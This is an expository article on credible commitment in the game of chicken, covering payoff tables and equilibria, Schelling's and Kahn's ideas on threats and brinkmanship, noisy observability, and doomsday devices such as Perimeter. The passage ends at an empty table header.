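# Credible commitment in the game of chicken: giving up options, feigned madness and the decision theories of advanced agents

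## The game of chicken and the origin of the steering-wheel image

Chicken is a two-player game in which each player does best by holding firm while the other yields, and both do worst if neither yields. In the usual story, two drivers speed towards each other along the middle of a road. A driver who swerves alone loses face, and if neither swerves they crash. Political scientists and economists use the game to model crises in which two sides make incompatible demands, especially nuclear confrontations. Biologists know it as Hawk-Dove and apply it to animals competing for a territory. *Evolutionary games on graphs* treats Chicken, Hawk-Dove and a third version called Snowdrift as mathematically equivalent.

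The best-known tactic in the game is to pull off the steering wheel and throw it out of the window while the other driver is looking. Whoever does this can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to choose between a small humiliation and a crash. Keeping the steering wheel is a disadvantage because the opponent acts on a prediction, and can expect a driver who is able to swerve to do so. By contrast, a person deciding alone loses nothing by having an extra option, because they can always ignore it.

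Game theorists call such an act a commitment. It removes one of a player's own options, or attaches a penalty to it, before the other player decides. Here it serves to back up a threat, which is a declared response to the other player's conduct that would also hurt the player who carries it out. A threat is credible when the other player has reason to expect the threatener to go through with it. Anyone can say "I will drive straight whatever you do", but this is hard to believe from a sane driver with a working steering wheel.

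### Payoffs and equilibria

Call the drivers Ann and Ben. The worked examples below all use the following payoffs, with Ann's number first in each cell.

| | Ben swerves | Ben goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Ann goes straight** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The sizes of the payoffs are arbitrary. This is a game of chicken because each driver prefers winning to a draw, a draw to losing, and losing to crashing. *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) uses only ranks, from 4 for winning to 1 for the crash. Ranks are enough to find the outcomes in which each driver picks one action for certain, but any calculation with probabilities needs actual magnitudes.

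A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If Ben swerves, Ann's best response is to go straight, which gives her +1 instead of 0. If Ben goes straight, her best response is to swerve, which gives her −1 instead of −10. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each player, that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing strategy alone. The mathematician John Nash proposed it in 1951 as a general way of solving games (Myerson 2009, *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*).

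Two cells of the table pass this test. In one, Ann goes straight and Ben swerves, and in the other, Ben goes straight and Ann swerves. These are the game's pure equilibria, so called because neither driver randomises. The draw is not an equilibrium, because either driver could get +1 by going straight instead. The crash is not an equilibrium either, because a driver who swerved instead would lose 1 rather than 10.

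Both pure equilibria are stable, but nothing in the table favors one over the other. Ann prefers the first and Ben the second, and their positions are otherwise identical. If Ann throws out her steering wheel, she can no longer swerve, which deletes the top row. Ben must then choose between swerving for −1 and driving straight for −10, so he swerves, and Ann gets the equilibrium she prefers.

There is also a third equilibrium, in which both drivers randomise. Suppose Ben goes straight with probability q. Ann's expected payoff from each action is then

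- going straight: (1 − q)(+1) + q(−10) = 1 − 11q
- swerving: (1 − q)(0) + q(−1) = −q

Ann is willing to randomise only if the two expected payoffs are equal, and 1 − 11q = −q gives q = 1/10. The game is symmetric, so in the mixed equilibrium each driver goes straight one time in ten and expects a payoff of −0.1. Both swerve in 81% of encounters, exactly one swerves in 18%, and they crash in 1%. Both would be better off if they could agree to swerve every time, for a payoff of 0, but a driver who expected the other to keep the agreement would do better by going straight.

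The 1/10 is also a threshold. Ben should go straight if he thinks the chance that Ann will go straight is below 10%, and swerve if he thinks it is above 10%. Because a crash would be so bad, a modest suspicion that Ann cannot or will not turn makes swerving his better choice.

In the mixed equilibrium, making a crash worse lowers each driver's expected loss, which can seem backwards. If each driver loses C in a crash instead of 10, the same algebra gives q = 1/C, and the chance of a crash is 1/C². When C is 1,000, the drivers crash once in a million encounters on average, and each driver's expected loss falls from 0.1 to 0.001. This result depends on both drivers knowing the payoffs and randomizing with exactly the right probabilities, which would be difficult for teenagers or governments.

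*Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015) reports that in experiments with a single round of chicken, people have cooperated about half the time. The mixed equilibrium in the example above predicts 90%, but that rate depends on the payoffs, so the gap alone does not refute the equilibrium. The paper also proposes a different solution. A best response holds the other driver's choice fixed, but two drivers in identical positions might each reason that the other will settle on the same probability. If both swerve with probability p, the wins and losses from the uneven outcomes cancel, and each driver expects −10(1 − p)². That is highest at p = 1, so both swerve. Whether a driver may treat the other's choice as moving along with their own matters a good deal when the players are copies of one another or can predict each other.

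People often confuse chicken with the prisoner's dilemma, the other standard two-player conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, while in chicken each does best by doing the opposite of the other. Changing only the crash payoff in the table turns chicken into a prisoner's dilemma. If each player lost 0.5 in a crash instead of 10, going straight would be best whatever the other did. Ann would then gain nothing by throwing away her steering wheel, because Ben would already expect her to go straight and would go straight too.

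### Who said what

The idea of winning by giving up one's own options is older than the steering-wheel image. In "An Essay on Bargaining" (1956), the American economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by visibly giving up the freedom to concede. The essay later became the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), and Myerson labels that chapter "commitment". The essay does not mention teenage drivers, but near the start Schelling asks which of two dynamite trucks backs up when they meet on a road wide enough for one.

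The image of teenagers playing chicken came from the film *Rebel Without a Cause* (1955), in which two boys drive stolen cars towards a cliff and the first to jump out is the chicken. One of them dies because his sleeve catches in the car door, an outcome that the game's payoff table doesn't cover because he neither swerves nor refuses to. In *Common sense and nuclear warfare* (1959), Bertrand Russell described a version in which two cars drive towards each other on a long straight road with a white line down the middle. He called it a sport "practised by some youthful degenerates" and compared it with the foreign policy of the nuclear powers.

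Russell was criticizing brinkmanship, the practice of pressing an opponent by creating a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls. The word was associated with John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state. In a 1956 interview, Dulles described a "necessary art" of getting to the verge of war without getting into it, and warned that a country too scared to go to the brink was lost. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy, retells the exchange in the New Statesman (2017). Russell objected that people thought the boys decadent for risking their own lives, while each side admired its own statesmen for risking hundreds of millions of other people's.

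Russell also predicted that the game might be played safely a few times, but that sooner or later statesmen would feel that "loss of face is more dreadful than nuclear annihilation", and neither side would swerve. This prediction combines a claim about repetition with a claim about what the players want. If each encounter carries a 1% chance of a crash, the chance of at least one crash passes one half at the 69th encounter, even if nobody becomes less sensible. The players' preferences could also change. If repeated play makes humiliation so painful that the payoff for swerving alone falls from −1 to −12, swerving alone is worse than crashing, and going straight is best whatever the other side does. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma rather than chicken, and no commitment, however visible, can make such an opponent swerve. The claim about repetition is hard to dispute, at least while the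 odds stay the same each time. The claim about preferences is a conjecture, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the most famous case since, does not support it. In Freedman's account, Kennedy was determined throughout to keep the crisis under control, and he combined toughness with proposals for a diplomatic way out.

Writers usually credit the steering-wheel image to Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation and then at the Hudson Institute, which he founded. It comes from his book *On Escalation* (1965), and Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah cited him for the tactic in their 1966 paper on the game. Kahn's skilful player gets into the car drunk and throws whisky bottles out of the window to show everyone how drunk he is. He wears very dark glasses to make it obvious that he cannot see much. Once the car is moving fast, he pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out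 of the window.

Kahn adds that the player has won if his opponent is watching, but has a problem if the opponent is not watching or if both players try it. People who repeat the story tend to leave this part out.

Throwing out the wheel gains Ann nothing if Ben doesn't see it. Suppose the drivers would otherwise have played the mixed equilibrium, and Ann throws out her wheel while Ben is adjusting his mirror. Ben still goes straight one time in ten, so Ann's expected payoff is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, the same as before. The chance of a crash rises from 1% to 10%, and Ben's expected payoff falls from −0.1 to −1.9. If both throw out their wheels, they crash for certain and each gets −10. Ann can count on +1 only if Kahn's two conditions hold, that Ben sees the throw and that he still has his own wheel. *Elements of Game Theory* needs both conditions for its claim that a player who is bound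 to hold firm, and makes this very clear, will always beat a rational opponent.

Kahn thought chicken was too simple a picture of an international crisis, and he did not offer the drunk driver as a model for governments. He suggested that the game would be more like a crisis if the cars started an unknown distance apart, at unknown speeds, on roads with several forks, so that the drivers could not be sure they were even on the same road. A review of *On Escalation* in The New York Review of Books in July 1965 quotes his warning about competing in risks: "If one takes risks, one may be unlucky and lose the gamble." It also quotes him as saying that the probability of war from playing chicken once too often may be very high. Bertrand Russell, who campaigned for disarmament, agreed with him about the danger of repeated play.

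Schelling took up the comparison a year later, in *Arms and Influence* (1966). He found the teenagers' contest less instructive than the chicken that ordinary drivers play every day, when they crowd each other on a highway, edge into a junction or speed up to warn a pedestrian not to cross. Nobody arranges these contests. They are hard to avoid because both sides must agree not to play, and a driver who publicly declines a challenge has in effect already yielded.

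In Schelling's view, what is usually at stake in the everyday version is how others expect a driver to behave next time, rather than the gap in the traffic. Someone who repeatedly gives way teaches others to count on it, and may cause an accident on the day they finally refuse, because nobody believes them. Reputation can also lead others to give way, as they do for taxis, hot rods and cars with driving-school plates. Nobody takes a learner for a fanatic, but people give way because they doubt that the learner could get out of the way in time.

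This complicates the payoff table at the start. In a one-off game, the −1 for swerving covers only the immediate embarrassment. Once onlookers and future opponents are watching, the −1 also has to include the concessions that a reputation for yielding will later force on the player, and the +1 has to include the concessions that a reputation for firmness will win from others. Both sides then have more reason to hold out over something trivial in itself. Russell feared the same development, but he describes it as a kind of vanity, while Schelling describes it as a calculation.

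Schelling found his earliest example of chicken in the *Iliad*. In the chariot race at the funeral games for Patroclus, the road narrows where winter rain has washed part of it away. Antilochus drives up alongside Menelaus, who shouts at him to hold back before they both crash. Antilochus whips his horses on as if he had not heard, and Menelaus slows down. Antilochus has not given up any options, since he still holds the reins and could pull in at any moment. He wins because Menelaus takes him to be reckless or deaf to warnings and is not willing to risk a crash.

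### One label for several ideas

Antilochus and the driver without a steering wheel both get the road, but for different reasons, and popular accounts often merge them. The mixture is sometimes loosely called "Schelling's madman strategy", but the word "madman" comes from Richard Nixon, who used it in 1969 for his own approach to North Vietnam. The strategist Daniel Ellsberg had lectured on the political uses of madness ten years earlier. Freedman, in the New Statesman, merges the two ideas when he describes both feigning drunkenness and throwing out the steering wheel as ways it could be "rational to appear irrational". Kahn himself encouraged this with his phrase "rationality of irrationality", which appears in a Hudson Institute collection of his remarks. He defined it broadly enough to cover any tactic that gains from irrational conduct or the expectation of it.

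At least three ideas are at work in Kahn's one drunk driver, and each asks Ben to believe something different:

- **Binding oneself.** The wheel is gone, so Ann cannot swerve. Ben needs to believe only this physical fact. Ann may be perfectly sober, and if she expects Ben to see the throw and react to it, throwing the wheel is the sensible thing to do.
- **Creating a shared risk.** A drunk driver at high speed may fail to swerve even if she wants to. Ben needs to believe that a crash could happen whatever either of them prefers, and in this game a chance above 10% is enough to move him.
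- **Seeming mad.** The bottles and the dark glasses suggest that Ann does not weigh death against embarrassment as other people do. Ben needs to believe something about her mind, and unlike a missing steering wheel this is something she could be faking.

In *National Security Strategy*, a set of teaching notes on deterrence, Slantchev (2014) lists reducing one's freedom of action, manipulating future payoffs and manipulating risk as separate ways to make a commitment credible. He does not list madness. Kahn's story does not include manipulating payoffs, but it is easy to add. Ann could bet a friend 20 that she will not swerve. Swerving would then leave her worse off than crashing, so she would drive straight even though she could still steer.

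## How giving up an option makes a threat believable

When Ann throws out her steering wheel, she makes what Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, called a strategic move, an act by which one player gets another to choose in her favor by changing what the other expects. Ben can still steer, and his payoff in each cell of the table is the same as before. The only change for him is that he now expects Ann to drive straight.

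### Commitments, threats, promises and warnings

A player who makes an unconditional commitment fixes what they will do, regardless of what the other player does. Schelling gives the example of a person who avoids an unwelcome invitation by arranging an earlier engagement or, failing that, by deliberately catching a cold.

A threat commits a player to a response to something the other might do. A landowner who tells a trespasser he will shoot is making a threat, because he would rather not kill anyone even if the trespasser ignores him. If he says he will call the police, Schelling would call it a warning, because he has every reason to call them anyway and is only telling the trespasser his true incentives. The warning works if the trespasser believes he has those incentives. But the trespasser can work out that a landowner who threatens to shoot will later want to back down.

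A promise, like a threat, commits a player to something he may later want to avoid, but the other player welcomes it. Schelling's example is a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and would like to release his victim. The victim would gladly promise not to identify him, but they need a way to make the promise binding. Schelling suggests that the victim could confess to something that would expose him to blackmail. The person who receives a promise can enforce or waive it, whereas the commitment behind a threat is useless if the person being threatened can cancel it.

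Threats often need promises to go with them. A government that wants spies to come forward has to promise immunity to those who do, as well as threaten to hunt down the rest, because a spy who expects the same punishment either way will stay hidden.

In chicken, throwing out the steering wheel commits Ann to driving straight whatever Ben does, which makes her threat believable. She already wants to drive straight if Ben swerves. If he drives straight too, she would be tempted to swerve, but without a wheel she can't. In other conflicts, an unconditional commitment would be pointless. A country that wants to prevent an invasion has to make war certain if the invasion comes and avoidable if it doesn't, so it gains nothing by making war certain in both cases.

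Preventing an invasion by threat is deterrence, which means threatening someone to stop them from acting. Threatening someone to make them act is compellence, a word Schelling coined in *Arms and Influence*. A deterrent threat can stand for decades, and the side making it doesn't have to act unless the other side does what it was warned not to do. A compellent threat needs a deadline, because otherwise the other side can keep putting off complying.

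Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, had already described one way to add time pressure, by starting with a mild punishment that gets worse the longer it lasts. A landlord can remove tenants more easily by shutting off the utilities than by threatening to evict them by force. Schelling thought the same tactic had moved de Gaulle's forces out of a province they occupied in northern Italy in June 1945, after they had announced that they would treat any attempt by their allies to dislodge them as a hostile act. Ann's throw is also compellent, since Ben is already driving at her and has to turn. The speed of the cars sets his deadline.

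### Solving the game backwards

In the payoff table, both drivers choose at once, so the table can't show one of them throwing out the steering wheel beforehand. Suppose instead that the game has two stages. Ann first keeps the wheel or throws it out, and Ben sees which. Then both drive. We can solve a game like this by working backwards from the end.

- If Ann has thrown out the wheel, Ben swerves to avoid the crash, and Ann gets +1.
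- If Ann has kept the wheel, they play ordinary chicken with its three equilibria. Ann can expect +1, −1 or −0.1, depending on which of them they play.

Throwing out the wheel therefore guarantees Ann +1, and keeping it never gives her more. She throws it out unless she is already sure that Ben will swerve, in which case it makes no difference.

Nash equilibrium alone does not guarantee this answer. Suppose Ben announces that he will drive straight even if Ann throws out her wheel, and Ann believes him, keeps it and swerves. She gets −1, and would have got −10 by throwing the wheel out. Ben gets +1, the most he can get. Neither would gain by changing plans alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium of the two-stage game. But it depends on a threat that Ben never has to carry out. If Ann did throw out her wheel, he would get −10 by driving straight and −1 by swerving.

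Subgame perfection rules out equilibria of this kind. A subgame is a part of the game that begins at a point where everyone knows exactly what has happened so far. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the players' plans are best responses to each other in every subgame, including those they never reach. Ben's only best response in the subgame after the throw is to swerve, so the plan he announced cannot be part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The German economist Reinhard Selten introduced subgame perfection in 1965, and Myerson counts him among the readers deeply influenced by *The Strategy of Conflict*.

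Now suppose that Ann keeps the wheel and shouts "I will not swerve". The second stage still has the same four cells and three equilibria. Ben cannot treat the shout as evidence of what Ann means to do, because she would shout the same thing either way. If she drives straight, she gets +1 instead of −10 when he swerves, and if she swerves, she gets 0 instead of −1. If Ben happens to believe her, he will swerve, and Ann then has good reason to drive straight. But he can just as well ignore the shout or shout the same thing back.

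Ann's own loss in a crash does not affect the backward solution. Schelling disagreed with R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who wrote a standard 1950s textbook on game theory and had held that a plausible threat must hurt the other side more than the threatener. If Ann lost 100 in a crash and Ben lost only 10, Ben would still swerve once her wheel was gone, because he would be choosing between −1 and −10. Similarly, a driver can threaten to smash an old car with a new one. The relative size of the losses matters only when the threat might fail.

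### Substitutes for the steering wheel

Most bargainers have nothing like a steering wheel to throw away, and Schelling spent much of his 1956 essay on what they can do instead. He had worked on the Marshall Plan, the American aid program for postwar Europe, and then reviewed foreign-aid proposals for the White House. In *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, Fontaine (2024) traces the essay to negotiations over that aid and finds that military uses came only after Schelling spent the summer of 1957 at RAND. Fontaine also questions how well the tactic works against enemies. Allies who disagree about terms both expect to reach a deal, but an enemy may not want to negotiate at all.

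An army that burns the bridge behind it commits itself much as a driver does by removing the steering wheel. It cannot retreat, so it has to fight, and an attacker who knows this can no longer hope to scare it off. Schelling gives the more extreme example of a person who visibly carries enough explosives to kill himself and anyone who assaults him. Such a person deters an attacker better if he has no control over the explosives, because the attacker then cannot count on him to keep them from going off.

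A tripwire leaves retreat possible but makes it very damaging to the side that retreats. In the 1950s people called the American troops in Europe a tripwire. They were too few to stop a Soviet invasion, but an invader would have had to kill or capture them, and an American president could hardly have stayed out of the war after that. The journalist Walter Lippmann compared such a force to the plate-glass window of a jewelry store, which anyone can break but not without causing an uproar. Schelling added that the soldiers' wives and children may have been a more persuasive tripwire than the soldiers.

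Another method is to send an agent who has no authority to concede. If a company's board authorizes its buyer to pay at most $16,000 for a house and then does not meet again for months, a seller who knows this has no reason to haggle with the buyer. American diplomats are in a similar position when Congress has fixed their terms by law and will not reconvene in time to change them. An agent may also have his own motives for carrying out a threat, which is why extortionists hire sadists. An insurance company can threaten a lawsuit more convincingly than the driver it insures because it has to protect its reputation for future accidents. The same reasoning lay behind proposals to give nuclear weapons to European governments, which might be less hesitant than Washington to use them in a war on their own soil.

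A bargainer can also commit himself through a contract with a third party. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and he bets someone $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000 for it. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in all, so he would rather walk away, and he can show the seller the contract to prove it. Schelling noted that the seller can get around this by offering the person who took the bet a small sum to cancel it, and threatening to sell for $16,000 if they refuse, in which case the bet would pay them nothing. Betting with many people makes this harder, because the seller would have to find and pay them all.

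The bet also has to be above 9. Ann's bet of 20 with a friend commits her to driving straight, but a bet of 8 would not, because Ben could see that she would still rather swerve and pay than crash.

Reputation can commit a bargainer just as a bet can. A union that bargains with many employers can say that if it gives way to one, it will have to give way to all. This works only if the other employers learn what the union demanded and what it accepted, so a union that wants to bind itself insists on publicity, and an employer who wants to prevent this insists on secrecy. Union leaders can also stir up their members until the leaders would lose their jobs if they settled for less than they demanded. They can then truthfully tell management that they can't prevent a strike if their demand isn't met.

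When a large threat is hard to believe, breaking it into small ones may help. A donor country is unlikely to cut off all aid over some misspent money, and the recipient knows it. Threatening a small cut for each small misuse is more believable, and after a few cuts the recipient learns to expect the rest.

A bargainer can also commit by cutting off communication. In Schelling's example, a couple is arguing over the telephone about where to meet for dinner, and the wife wins by saying where she is going and hanging up. The same method protects people from threats, since a racketeer cannot sell protection to someone he can never find at home. A compulsory secret ballot takes away voters' power to prove how they voted, so they cannot sell their votes and nobody gains by threatening them.

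A person who is unreachable before the other side commits itself may discourage the other side from making a threat. Leaving town after that commitment, just before the messenger arrives, gains nothing, because the other side is already bound to carry out a threat that its target has not heard.

### When the throw works

Each of these devices works only if the player cannot undo the act and the opponent sees it, understands it and still has time to yield.

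If Ben knew that Ann had a spare steering wheel on the back seat, throwing hers out would not convince him that she couldn't swerve. Bargainers usually leave themselves a subtler way out, such as vague wording. In 1950 the agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. Schelling thought this plan implausible because the agency had never set the baseline amounts it would add to or subtract from. Without them, nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had rewarded or punished anyone.

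An opponent may also see an act without understanding it. Schelling imagines one gunman with six bullets holding up twenty men. The twenty could make him surrender by threatening to rush him together, if he believed they would do it. If he understands only a foreign language, they cannot convey this threat in words. An opponent may also understand a threat but be unable to comply. Threatening a government does little good if the government cannot control the people whose conduct provoked the threat.

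Schelling explained the timing of a commitment with a doctrine from accident law, the last clear chance. Before a collision, each party passes a point after which it can no longer prevent the crash, and the two may reach that point at different times. For her threat to work, Ann has to pass hers while Ben can still prevent the crash. If she throws out the steering wheel too late for him to turn, she only makes the crash certain.

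Schelling cites a real case from Japan, where in May 1957 striking railway workers sat down on the tracks at more than 300 stations. An engineer could stop his train, so the strikers could count on him to do it. In a footnote, Schelling proposes that the engineer set the train moving slowly, climb down in plain view, and walk through the station to jump back on when the train catches up. The strikers then have to get off the tracks. They can beat this by chaining themselves to the rails and throwing away the key, but only if they convince the engineer before he leaves the cab that they have done so.

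Throwing the wheel helps Ann only if Ben is likely enough to see it. Suppose Ben goes straight unless he sees the wheel leave the car, and he sees it with probability p if Ann throws it. If he sees it, he swerves and Ann gets +1. If he misses it, they crash and she gets −10. Her expected payoff from throwing is p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10, while swerving would give her −1. Throwing is better when 11p − 10 > −1, so p must be above 9/11, or about 82%.

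At that threshold the chance of a crash is 2/11, so throwing out the wheel is barely worth it if Ben sees her do it five times in six. The size of Ann's own loss in a crash matters only if Ben might miss the wheel. If she lost 100 instead of 10, the required probability would rise to 99/101, about 98%.

The threshold also depends on what Ben does when he doesn't see a throw. If he plays the mixed equilibrium, an unseen throw leaves Ann no worse off, as when he was adjusting his mirror, so any chance that he notices makes the throw worthwhile for her.

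### What a little noise does

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, went further and argued that even slight noise in what the second player observes eliminates the advantage of moving first. His example comes from a different kind of game, in which two firms choose how much to produce. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through it with these payoffs, the leader's first:

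| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The follower does best by matching the leader's choice. If the follower sees that choice perfectly, the leader chooses S, the follower matches it, and the leader gets 5. If they choose at the same time, the leader is better off with C whatever the follower does, so both play C and the leader gets 4, which is 1 less than with the power to commit.

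Now suppose the follower sees a signal of the leader's move that is occasionally wrong. If the follower is certain that the leader plays S, a contrary signal must be an error, so the follower ignores it and plays S regardless. But a leader who knows this will switch to C and collect 6, so there is no equilibrium in which the leader is certain to play S. If neither player randomizes, the only equilibrium left is the one where both play C. This holds even if the signal is right 999 times in 1,000.

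van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's claim depends on excluding randomized strategies. If these are allowed, there is always an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation when the noise is small. In the example, with a signal that is right 99% of the time, the leader plays S 99% of the time. The occasional C gives the follower a reason to pay attention to the signal. The follower matches an S signal every time and a C signal about half the time, and the leader's expected payoff is 4.99. Turocy finds that an equilibrium of this kind exists as long as the signal is right at least 75% of the time.

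So the theory allows both outcomes. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested which one people reach. They gave 120 economics students in Berlin a game with the same structure, using signals that were right 100%, 99% or 90% of the time. In each version, 20 leaders each played five rounds, with a different follower in each round.

| Accuracy of signal | Leaders playing S, round 1 | Leaders playing S, round 5 |
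|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 99% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 90% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

At first, the leaders with the noisiest signal mostly did not try to commit, as Bagwell's result would suggest. With experience they committed more often, and by the end almost all leaders with 1% noise were committing. Huck and Müller think the students with perfect signals got bored, which would explain why they did no better than the rest. The experiment supports van Damme and Hurkens, at least for students playing for about 25 marks each.

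Noise undermines commitment less in chicken than in Bagwell's example. Bagwell proved that the noisy game has the same equilibria without randomizing as the game in which both players move at once. His example has only one such equilibrium, which the leader dislikes, but chicken has two, and Ann wins in one of them. If Ben expects her to throw out the wheel, he swerves regardless of what he thinks he saw, so she has no reason to change her plan. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) proves more generally that, except in games with specially chosen payoffs, small noise leaves at least one subgame-perfect outcome approximately intact.

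Ann is no longer guaranteed that Ben will swerve. Subgame perfection used to rule out the equilibrium in which Ben insists on driving straight, but it no longer can, because Ben never knows for certain that the wheel is gone. If he is sure that Ann would never throw out her wheel, and he sometimes imagines things, he will take the object flying past for a hubcap and drive on. Knowing this, Ann keeps the wheel and swerves.

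In chicken, slight noise defeats Ann only if Ben had almost ruled out the throw beforehand. Suppose Ben is right 99% of the time about whether she threw the wheel, both when she did and when she didn't, and Ann always swerves if she still has it. If he initially gives the throw one chance in 1,000, seeing it raises his estimate to about 9%. That is just below the 10% at which he should swerve, so he drives on. If he starts at one chance in 500, his estimate rises to about 17%, and he swerves. The problem also disappears if he can miss a real throw but never sees one that didn't happen. Seeing the throw is then proof, and Ann only has to worry about the 82%.

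Ben might also not bother to look. *The Fragility of Commitment* proves that in many standard games, if observing the leader's action has a small cost, the effect is the same as if the follower could not see it at all. A follower who is sure what the leader has done will not check, so the leader cannot gain by committing. The result weakens when players make mistakes, as real people do, because the follower can then learn something by looking.

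### Doomsday machines

The extreme version of the steering-wheel idea is a machine that retaliates without a human decision. Schelling described something close to this in 1960, in a story from the first years of the atomic age. Some journalists had speculated that the earth's atmosphere could withstand only a certain number of nuclear explosions before a chain reaction destroyed it. Someone suggested exploding all but one of that number, openly and dramatically, so that everyone would know that using another nuclear weapon would end the world.

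Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) features a commitment that meets some of the conditions and fails others. The Soviet Union has built a device that will destroy all human and animal life if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons, and nobody can switch it off. A deranged American general sends his bombers to attack without the president's permission. The president learns that the machine exists only after this, because the Soviet leader had planned to announce it the following Monday. The machine is irreversible and easy to understand, but nobody outside the Soviet Union has seen it. Dr. Strangelove, the president's adviser, points out that the machine is useless if it is kept secret.

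Announcing the machine earlier might not have prevented the attack, because the machine threatens the American government, which did not order it. The general who did has also used a commitment tactic. He has sealed off his base and kept the bombers' recall code to himself, hoping the president will decide that joining the attack is safer than waiting for the Soviet reply. The two governments work together to stop the bombers, but one gets through. The machine's threat would be convincing because nobody can stop the machine, but for the same reason the machine is fatal when an attack occurs that the threat could not have prevented.

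The Soviet Union later built a system for retaliating after its leaders were dead, though it was less automatic than the one in the film. The system, named Perimeter and often called the Dead Hand by Western writers, went into service in the mid-1980s. If an attack destroyed normal communications, rockets would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles. According to Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on nuclear command systems, the leadership first had to activate Perimeter in a crisis. The system then checked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and for a loss of contact with the high command. Even if it found both, a few duty officers in a deep bunker had to decide whether to launch. Soviet planners considered a version without the officers and, by most accounts, rejected it. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still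 in service, but outsiders do not know how it works today.

Perimeter was badly designed as a commitment device. The leaders could leave it off, and the officers could refuse to launch. It was also secret, and most Americans first heard of it in 1993, when Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, described it in the *New York Times*. Yarynich gave a different reason for building it. A leader who fears that a first strike will kill him before he can respond has a strong motive to launch as soon as radar shows incoming missiles, even though the warning may be false. If he knows that someone will retaliate after his death, he can wait to find out whether the attack is real.

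On this account Perimeter gave Soviet leaders an extra option, unlike throwing out a steering wheel, which removes one. Yarynich had reason to make the system sound prudent, but his explanation fits the secrecy, which makes no sense if the purpose was to frighten the Americans. Since 1993 Perimeter may also have deterred attacks, but a foreign government cannot check whether it is switched on or what the officers in the bunker would do.

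## Threatening a risk of disaster instead of certain disaster

Without a doomsday machine, a leader has trouble making a threat of nuclear war believable. Yet nuclear powers have put pressure on each other over Berlin, Taiwan and Cuba. Schelling argued that a leader who cannot credibly threaten to start a war can still credibly threaten to take a step that might lead to one. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance", and his account is the standard theory of brinkmanship.

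Schelling gives the example of two people in a rowing boat. If one says "row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", the other won't believe it. Rocking the boat is more persuasive, because it might tip over even though neither wants it to. But the person rocking it has to put both of them in real danger. To raise the risk of war, a government likewise has to do something that leaves everyone less sure that the crisis can be kept under control, such as sending more troops or introducing a new weapon. It cannot raise the risk by announcing that it was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today.

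### The climbers and the chess game

In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling imagined two climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff, so that if one falls, he drags the other down. On firm ground with a clearly marked edge, a climber can't frighten the other by walking towards the edge, because he can always stop. On loose gravel that slopes more and more steeply, a climber who moves closer endangers them both without pretending that he will jump. The climber less willing to bear the risk gives way.

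In the same book he altered the rules of chess to show what chance adds. He added a fourth outcome, disaster, which is worse for each player than losing. In the first version, disaster occurs automatically if one player's queen and the other player's knight are both across the center line. Two players who can see the board will never let this happen. If White's queen crosses first, Black has to keep his knights on his own side, so the rule gives the advantage to whoever crosses first.

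In the second version, the referee rolls a die when the two pieces are across the line, and disaster occurs only if it shows a one. If both pieces are still there after the next move, the referee rolls again. Black can now send a knight across even though White's queen is already there. White then has to choose between withdrawing the queen and facing another roll. A sane player might take this gamble, although the same move would have been suicidal in the first version.

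Unlike a driver who has thrown out her steering wheel, Black can still back down later by withdrawing the knight. But the first roll comes before White can respond, so both players bear that risk even if the threat works. By contrast, if Ann throws out her wheel and Ben sees this and swerves, nobody is in danger.

With Ann and Ben's payoffs, a single die is only just safe enough to use. If Ann must risk one roll before Ben gives way, she expects (5/6)(+1) + (1/6)(−10) = −0.83, slightly better than the −1 she would get by giving way herself. If two faces of the die meant disaster, she would expect −2.67 and would do better to concede. Schelling argues more generally that an excessive threat is self-defeating when the danger begins as soon as the threat is made, but merely superfluous when nothing happens unless the opponent misbehaves.

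### How much risk is usable

Suppose Ann loosens her steering wheel in front of Ben instead of throwing it out. If Ben drives straight, she will try to swerve at the last moment, and the wheel will come off in her hands with probability p. If the wheel holds, she swerves and he wins. If he swerves first, she doesn't need to turn and they don't crash.

Ben's expected payoffs are then

- driving straight: (1 − p)(+1) + p(−10) = 1 − 11p
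- swerving: −1

He should swerve if p is above 2/11, or about 18%. In the ordinary game the threshold was 10%, because Ann might have swerved at the same time and given him a draw. Here she swerves only after he has refused to, so he is certain to lose 1 if he yields.

If Ann knew that Ben would respond this way, she could make p as large as she liked. But he may be unable or unwilling to yield, perhaps because his own wheel is stuck. Call the probability of this t. If Ben is immovable, Ann gets −10 with probability p and −1 otherwise, for an average of −1 − 9p. Provided that p is large enough to move an ordinary Ben, her expected payoff from the threat is

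(1 − t)(+1) + t(−1 − 9p) = 1 − 2t − 9tp

Conceding at once gives her −1, so she gains by making the threat only if p is below 2(1 − t)/(9t). This limit is lower the more likely Ben is to be immovable.

| Chance that Ben is immovable | Smallest risk that moves an ordinary Ben | Largest risk worth threatening |
|---|---|---|
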